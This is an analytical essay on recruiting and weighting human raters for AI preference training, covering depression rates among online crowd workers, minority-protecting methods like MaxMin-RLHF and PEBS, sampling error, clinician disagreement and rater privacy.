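It is simpler to ask raters whether each answer is acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 people in Malaysia judge answers this way. Each question had three answers, and three people judged each set. For 85 of the 107 questions (79%), more than one answer had the approval of at least two of the three people. Training that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the others.

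The 79% figure is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of questions would have had more than one answer with majority support. Still, the study shows that people often find several answers acceptable when they don't have to choose just one.

In the test case, the result would depend on how raters interpret "acceptable". If the 60% who barely prefer B accepted both answers and the 40% who strongly prefer A accepted only A, A would win by 100% to 60%. If everyone accepted only their favourite, B would win by 60% to 40%.

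### Tests with simulated raters

Most tests of methods that protect the worst-off group have used artificial raters. Chakraborty and colleagues created a pool in which 80% of raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. With ordinary training, GPT-2, a small language model, wrote positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while with MaxMin-RLHF it wrote reviews that were both positive and short.

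In a larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated the raters. A single reward model correctly predicted 70% of the minority's choices when the two groups were the same size, but only 42% when the majority was ten times as large. A language model trained with MaxMin-RLHF beat the original model in 60% of comparisons judged by the minority's preferences, while a model given ordinary training on the unequal groups won 45%. However, MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned from equal groups, and a model given ordinary training on equal groups won 52%. Chakraborty and colleagues used only 50 test questions, so chance could explain much of the remaining 8-point difference.

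Mukherjee and colleagues found that MaxMin-RLHF works poorly when the worst-off group makes up less than about 20% of raters, because its reward model has too little data. In their film-review test, with a minority of 1%, MaxMin-RLHF gave the minority an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.81 for training on the minority's true preferences. They raised the score to 0.69 by learning shared features from everybody's data. On mathematics problems, their method did better than MaxMin-RLHF for minorities of 10% or less, but worse at 15% and 20%.

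If raters resembled US adults, about 7% would have had a depressive episode in the past year, so it would probably be hard to learn that group's preferences separately with MaxMin-RLHF. The simulated minorities wanted different things from the majority. Neither study tested a group that wanted the same things less strongly or chose less consistently.

In the simulation by Aouad and colleagues, the sign estimator also learned values closer to the group's average than ordinary training did. The angle between the learned and true values fell from 63 to 41 degrees, where 0 is a perfect match. Sorting the simulated raters into two groups with the algorithm from MaxMin-RLHF also beat ordinary training, but by less. Three or five groups did worse than two.

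### Tests with real raters

PEBS has the most detailed results from real people. With one average conversion for everyone, predictions of PRISM raters' scores were typically off by 25.5 points out of 100. PEBS reduced this by 8.6%, to 23.3 points, and improved predictions of harm ratings in *PluriHarms* by 9.7%. On PRISM, its predictions were more accurate for 71.9% of raters and less accurate for the rest. New raters had to give at least five scores before PEBS beat the average conversion.

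These results provide little evidence about reward sensitivity, because most of the gain on PRISM came from the offsets. Adjusting offsets alone improved predictions by about 7.5%, and adding slopes added only about one percentage point. An offset raises or lowers all of a person's scores equally, so it does not affect how much they prefer one answer to another.

Raj also relabelled PRISM comparisons with the adjusted scores and trained new models on them. For raters who were not in the training data, the share of correctly predicted choices rose by 8.8 percentage points with one language model and 12.9 with another. That is a much larger benefit, and relabelling, unlike the basic method, can change which answer wins. But better predictions on average do not show that people with weak preferences gained influence.

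Personalised methods have also improved predictions for real raters. In a stricter PRISM test that held out whole conversations, a 2026 personalised reward model called P-GenRM reduced errors by 8.1%, against 5.9% for PEBS. Movva and colleagues predicted people's choices in the Community Alignment dataset better after learning individual weights from a few examples per person. P-GRPO's tests on real data used people's film and music histories and book reviews rather than ratings of AI answers. It correctly predicted a person's next film from four options 65.8% of the time, compared with 63.8% for ordinary GRPO.

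None of these tests compared raters with and without depression, anhedonia or addiction. Raj checked whether six characteristics, including age, education and politics but not mental health, could replace individual adjustment. Only gender had a clear effect, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets.

A company that already collects scores could use the slopes from PEBS to look for an effect of depression, adding only a depression questionnaire and attention checks. If raters with depression see smaller differences between answers, their slopes should be lower on average. To check that the lower slopes don't just come from avoiding high and low numbers, the company could also ask the same raters to choose between pairs of answers. Raters who merely avoid those numbers would still choose consistently.

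## Whom to recruit as raters

A company can also change who gives the ratings. If each rater with depression has slightly less influence on the pooled result, recruiting more of them could make up the difference. In the earlier example, 74 of 1,000 raters had depression and each had 87% of the usual influence, so adding 11 more would restore the group's influence. Whether a company needs them depends on who is already in its pool.

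### Depression among online workers

The most careful evidence comes from Mechanical Turk, where Agley and colleagues tested attention checks. In *The Turker Blues* (2019), Ophir, Sisso and colleagues gave the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression scale, to 2,692 US workers in mid-2018 and to 2,354 that October. They counted workers as having major depression if they reported at least five symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest, on more than half the days in the past two weeks. They also looked for signs of carelessness, such as impossibly fast reading or long runs of identical answers.

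| Workers | Major depression, mid-2018 | Major depression, October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every attention check | 12.9% | 11.0% |
| Failed one check | 26.0% | 26.1% |
| Failed two or more | 31.5% | 55.1% |
| Suspicious internet address | 38.6% | 61.9% |

Careless and fake workers made depression look much more common than it was, but even among workers who passed every check, the rate was 1.6 to 3.6 times that of the general population. The range is wide because Ophir and colleagues used two estimates of the general rate. Psychiatry's diagnostic manual gives a yearly figure of 7%, while a national survey found 3.6%. The survey is the fairer comparison because it used the PHQ-9, and the rates in the two samples were 3.6 and 3.1 times the survey's rate.

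Interviewers asked the national survey's questions face to face, and people may admit fewer symptoms to an interviewer than to a website. But workers were about twice as likely to report taking medication for depression (15.5% against 7.1%), so the difference in symptoms is probably real.

Differences in age, income, health and habits accounted for 43% of the gap in depression between MTurk workers and the general population. Most of that came from exercise, sleep and time spent sitting. Poor sleep is also a symptom of depression, so these habits may result from the illness rather than explain why workers have it more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *MTurk Workers Are More Depressed* suggests that the rest may arise because people with depression are drawn to paid surveys they can do at home, or because the work itself lowers workers' mood.

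A small survey is consistent with the second explanation but does not establish it. Qiu, Gadiraju and Zheng (2025), in *HealthInsights*, questioned 135 people on Mechanical Turk and 148 on Prolific. The Mechanical Turk workers reported worse emotional well-being and found their tasks more emotionally demanding. Of these workers, 81% spent more than three hours a day on the platform, while 63% of the Prolific workers spent less than one. However, people who were already unhappy might have taken on more of this work, and the survey did not measure depression.

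Prolific's workers may also have high rates of depression and anxiety. In *Automated Screening for Social Anxiety, Generalized Anxiety, and Depression*, 31 of 84 Prolific participants (37%) screened positive for depression, well above the rate in the general Canadian population. *Acoustic and Linguistic Features of Impromptu Speech and Their Association With Anxiety* reports anxiety above the screening threshold in 540 of 1,744 Prolific participants (31%), compared with about 10% of the public. Studies of mental health may attract people with a personal interest in it, so both figures could be too high for the site as a whole.

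If a company drew its raters from a pool like the October 2018 sample, people with depression would probably have more influence than their share of the population would give them. They would make up 11% of raters, compared with 3.6% of the population by the same measure. If each had 87% of the usual influence, together they would have 9.7% of the pool's total influence. Each person's influence would have to fall to about 30% of the usual level for the group's share to match its 3.6% share of the population. On these numbers, a supporter of equal say should worry that the group has too much influence.

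Nobody knows whether commercial pools look like this. Company raters may differ from the workers in these studies because of how companies select and filter them. OpenAI's 2022 account of InstructGPT is unusually detailed. About 40 contractors did the rating, and 19 of them answered a voluntary survey that covered gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not health. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives no breakdown of the company's crowd workers.

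### Who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down

Many chatbots also let users rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Rating is optional, so people with little energy or motivation might do it less often. If 7.4% of users had depression and they rated half as often as other users, they would supply only 3.8% of the ratings. That would reduce their influence by about half, far more than the 13% reduction from weaker preferences.

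There are also reasons to expect the opposite. A click takes almost no effort, and a meta-analysis by Halahakoon and colleagues found no clear difference between people with and without depression in how fast they respond for a reward. Sehgal and colleagues found that people with more symptoms looked to ChatGPT for support more often, and a person who has just felt comforted or let down may be especially keen to say so.

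No published study appears to have compared how often people with and without depression leave unprompted ratings. A company could make this comparison by paying a random sample of users to rate their conversations and answer a short symptom questionnaire. It could then check which of them had already been leaving ratings without being asked.

### Why a representative sample is too small

A company that wanted to avoid all these biases could recruit a representative sample of the population. Suppose it recruits 1,000 people, 50 of whom have depression, and each person compares answers A and B once. The standard error of the share who choose A, which measures how far chance is likely to move it, is

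standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share and n is the number of people. When p is about 50%, the error is 1.6 percentage points for the whole sample but 7.1 points for the 50 people with depression. If 58% of those 50 chose A, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 72%. The company would not know whether most people with depression preferred A or B.

Asking each person to judge more pairs helps less than one might expect, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. If the company collected 20 comparisons from each of the 50 people to estimate how often the group prefers warmer answers, it would have 1,000 choices. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between choices by the same person, the standard error would be 2.7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 if all 1,000 choices were independent.

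It is more effective to recruit extra people with depression and then correct for their overrepresentation when estimating what the whole population wants. To make this correction, the company calculates each group's result separately and weights it by the group's share of the population.

| Sample of 1,000 | Raters with depression | Error for that group | Error for the population |
|---|---|---|---|
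| Representative | 50 | 7.1 points | 1.6 points |
| Extra raters with depression, then corrected | 300 | 2.9 points | 1.8 points |

The second sample gives a much better estimate for people with depression and only a slightly worse one for everybody. Finding 300 people with depression is feasible. *A crowdsourced megastudy of 12 digital single-session interventions for depression* (2026) enrolled 7,505 US adults with raised depressive symptoms through online recruitment sites between March and June 2025.

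### How much a group of raters can change a model

Better estimates are useful only if the group's ratings would lead to a different model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this for gender, politics and ethnicity. They had 1,095 Prolific participants in the US and Germany rate answers to gender-related questions on qualities including toxicity and emotional awareness. Then they trained seven language models on ratings from one group at a time.

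Training a model on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised its emotional awareness by about 5 percentage points, as did training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants'. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by about 3.5 points. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored these results. Its scores matched those of human experts 85% of the time, but they may reflect some groups' views of emotional awareness more closely than others'.

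How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more than whose ratings they used. The table shows how much toxicity fell compared with an untrained model.

| Ratings used | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 24.2 points |
| Average rating for each answer | 22.9 points |
| Majority rating for each answer | 15.8 points |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 3.9 points |

Raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, so requiring agreement left little to train on. Majority voting and averaging both reduce several ratings of an answer to one, so a shortage of data doesn't explain why majority voting did worse. Unlike a majority vote, averaging lets a dissenting rater shift the score.

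Ali and colleagues did not report participants' mental health. They compared models trained entirely on one group or another, and a small group in a mixed pool would have much less effect. If a group's influence is proportional to its size, one that makes up 7.4% of the pool and differs from the rest as much as liberals do from conservatives would move the model by less than half a point. Recruiting people with depression and pooling their ratings as usual would therefore change very little. The main benefit of recruiting them is that the company can look at their ratings separately.

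### Choosing between kinds of raters

A company has several options besides a sample of the general population, and each suits a different purpose.

| Raters | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of the population | Setting defaults for everyone | Includes few people with any one condition |
| Quotas by symptom level | Comparing groups | Requires questions about health |
| Sample of a product's users | Deciding how that product should behave | Misses people who tried it and gave up |
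| People with lived experience of an illness | Judging how replies feel to those who need them | Volunteers may differ from other patients |
| Clinicians | Judging clinical risk | Expensive, and they often disagree |

Matching raters to users makes sense under equal say, but the resulting pool could be very different from a population sample. About a quarter of the ChatGPT users in Sehgal and colleagues' study had at least moderate symptoms of depression, although people who volunteer their chat histories to researchers may not be typical users.

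Ordinary raters, not only clinicians, may be adequate for judging the tone of replies to people in distress. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025), 150 Prolific users and 23 licensed therapists rated therapists' and chatbots' answers to real questions from an online forum. Both groups found the chatbots' answers clearer, more respectful and more supportive. Ordinary raters also cost much less than clinicians. The study paid its Prolific users $10 for about 15 minutes, whereas clinicians in another study received $300 an hour.

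Clinicians' training should matter more for judging risk, but they don't agree about that either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists practised scoring together for 90 minutes, then rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health on eight qualities, from 1 to 5. The researchers estimated that real differences between replies accounted for between 9% (how well a reply explained the AI's limits) and 30% (active listening) of the variation in one psychiatrist's scores. Researchers usually consider anything below 40% poor.

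The psychiatrists disagreed least about replies concerning attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. According to the paper's abstract, they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, but its detailed results show slightly more disagreement about replies that might reinforce hallucinations (an average deviation of 0.602 points, against 0.598 for suicidal thoughts).

In interviews, one psychiatrist put avoiding harm first, another cared most about whether a reply would lead someone to seek help, and the third emphasised the user's culture and circumstances. The third also wanted a chatbot to state that it was an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, so this psychiatrist gave 92% of all replies a 2 for explaining the AI's limits. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from coherent clinical philosophies, and that averaging the scores produces a standard that none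 of the psychiatrists holds.

The interviews support this conclusion for the AI's limits, but the case is weaker for harm. The researchers interpret the third psychiatrist's high average score of 4.73 for severity of harm as a sign that this person saw more danger than the others. But a 5 in their scoring guide means "no foreseeable harm", so the third psychiatrist apparently saw the least danger. The measure of agreement also treats two people as disagreeing when one scores everything lower than the other. They could still prefer the same reply, so psychiatrists might agree more often if a company asked them which of two replies was better.

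People who have had a mental illness can judge replies from personal experience that most clinicians lack. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) surveyed 335 people who had experienced a mental disorder in the previous two years. Of these, 124 were students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and 211 came from Prolific. Among five qualities of good therapy, 62.7% of respondents put empathy first.

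That percentage makes the other qualities look less important than they were. Participants also rated each quality out of 5, and the averages all fell between 4.16 and 4.35. Most people put empathy slightly ahead of qualities like trust and active listening but wanted those almost as much, which a company would miss if it recorded only first choices.

The researchers wrote character profiles from 150 of the surveys and had GPT-5 play the characters. A hundred of these characters, rather than the participants, ranked the answers used for training, and the other 50 judged the finished models. A model trained only for empathy won 93.6% of its comparisons on empathy but 47.8% on safety. A model trained for both won 77.6% on empathy and 62.6% on safety. The researchers had added safety themselves, since it was not among the qualities in the survey.

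Six clinicians later compared answers from a model trained on safety and all the survey's qualities with answers from the original model, and generally preferred the trained model's answers. But their agreement about which answer was better overall was only slightly above chance (0.048, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

This method cannot show what happens to people with weak preferences, because GPT-5 determines how strongly each character prefers an answer. Beikzadeh and colleagues also set it to respond as consistently as possible. A real person with anhedonia might pick their preferred answer 62% of the time, but a character based on that person would pick the same one nearly every time. The survey is good evidence of what people with recent mental illness want from therapy, but to learn how they rate answers, a company would have to ask them to rate some.

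### Privacy, stigma and strain

Recruiting by symptoms means collecting health information from people who depend on the company for income. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation allows companies to process health data only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent. That consent must be freely given, and a rater who fears losing work may not feel free to refuse.

US law protects raters less than many might assume. The Americans with Disabilities Act generally stops employers from asking about disabilities before making a job offer, and restricts such questions afterwards. But its employment rules generally don't cover independent contractors, which many raters are. The main medical privacy law, HIPAA, mostly applies to healthcare providers and insurers. If a manager saw a rater's depression score and stopped sending them work, the rater might have little legal recourse.

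A company could recruit raters without asking about their mental health, because Prolific profiles can record whether someone has an ongoing mental health condition. It would still learn something private about everyone it recruited this way. Workers may have shared the information to help medical research rather than to improve a commercial chatbot, so the invitation should explain the purpose. Ali and colleagues, for example, told participants that their ratings would help train future language models.

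Publishing the data could also reveal a rater's diagnosis. A colleague might recognise the only 50-year-old woman from Portugal in a dataset and learn that she has depression. Beikzadeh and colleagues did not release their participants' survey answers, and they share anonymised data only with researchers who have ethics approval or an exemption. They also used invented details in their printed example profile.

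Rating could be hard on the people a company most wants to hear from. Someone with depression might spend hours reading messages from people who feel hopeless, and someone in recovery from alcohol use disorder might have to compare stories about drinking. Raters should be able to skip such material without losing pay. Even then, a small panel might have to do a large share of the most distressing work because its members know the illness well.

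A diagnosis of depression is a very poor way to identify people with low reward sensitivity. Suppose "low" means a score in the range of the bottom tenth of healthy people. If scores follow a bell curve and people with depression score 0.345 standard deviations lower on average, as in the studies that Halahakoon and colleagues combined, only about 17% of people with depression fall in that range. If 7.4% of adults have depression, they make up just 12% of everyone in that range. A quota based on diagnosis would mostly recruit people with ordinary reward sensitivity and miss most of those with low sensitivity.

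Relying on diagnoses also misses people who have symptoms but have never seen a doctor about them. *Failure to account for psychiatric symptoms* found more anxiety and depression among volunteers for UK psychology studies than in national surveys. A symptom questionnaire would include people without a diagnosis, and it is a reasonable way to find out whether people with depression want different things from a chatbot, but identifying who has weak preferences requires looking at the ratings.

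### A workable protocol

A company could hire raters without asking about their health, then invite them to a separate, voluntary study. Everyone invited would get the same payment, including those who skipped some or all of the health questions. An outside research group would keep the answers and give the company results only for groups large enough to hide individuals.

The study could use the PHQ-8, which leaves out the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts. If the researchers asked about suicide, they would need someone ready to respond when a rater reported being at risk. They would add a questionnaire about anhedonia and, for a study of addiction, questions about recent drinking or drug use and current craving.

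Raters should answer these questions in the same week as they rate, because symptoms change. In the 2026 megastudy, the PHQ-9 scores of people who received no treatment fell by 3 points in four weeks, and their first and second scores correlated at only 0.48. Some of that fall probably wasn't real improvement, since people selected for high scores tend to score lower the next time. Ophir and colleagues, who did not select workers by their scores, found a correlation of 0.79 over four months. Even so, a score from last year would misclassify some raters.

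Each rater would also see 15 to 20 of the comparisons twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend. The researchers would use the repeats to measure each group's consistency, and would not drop anyone for weak preferences. As in the experiment proposed earlier, the repeats should include both factual pairs and pairs that differ only in tone or humour, and the study would need attention checks. About 78% of the megastudy's participants came back after four weeks, so the researchers could retest many of the same people to see whether their ratings changed with their symptoms.

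The company would look at each group's results before pooling them. Suppose that, for conversations about loneliness, 60% of raters without depression prefer a cheerful reply, but only 40% of those with depression do. If 7.4% of the population has depression, the pooled figure is 58.5%, and the disagreement between the groups can't be seen from it. With 300 raters with depression, a result of 40% would be very unlikely if the group were evenly split.

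Separate results would also show whether raters with depression prefer different replies from everyone else, or prefer the same replies but choose them less consistently. If they are only less consistent, giving them more weight will not change which reply wins, and the company may not need to do anything. If they prefer different replies, as in the loneliness example, the company has to decide whose preference to follow. It could avoid imposing one answer on everybody by having the chatbot ask lonely users whether they want cheering up or just someone to listen, which doesn't require knowing whether they are depressed.
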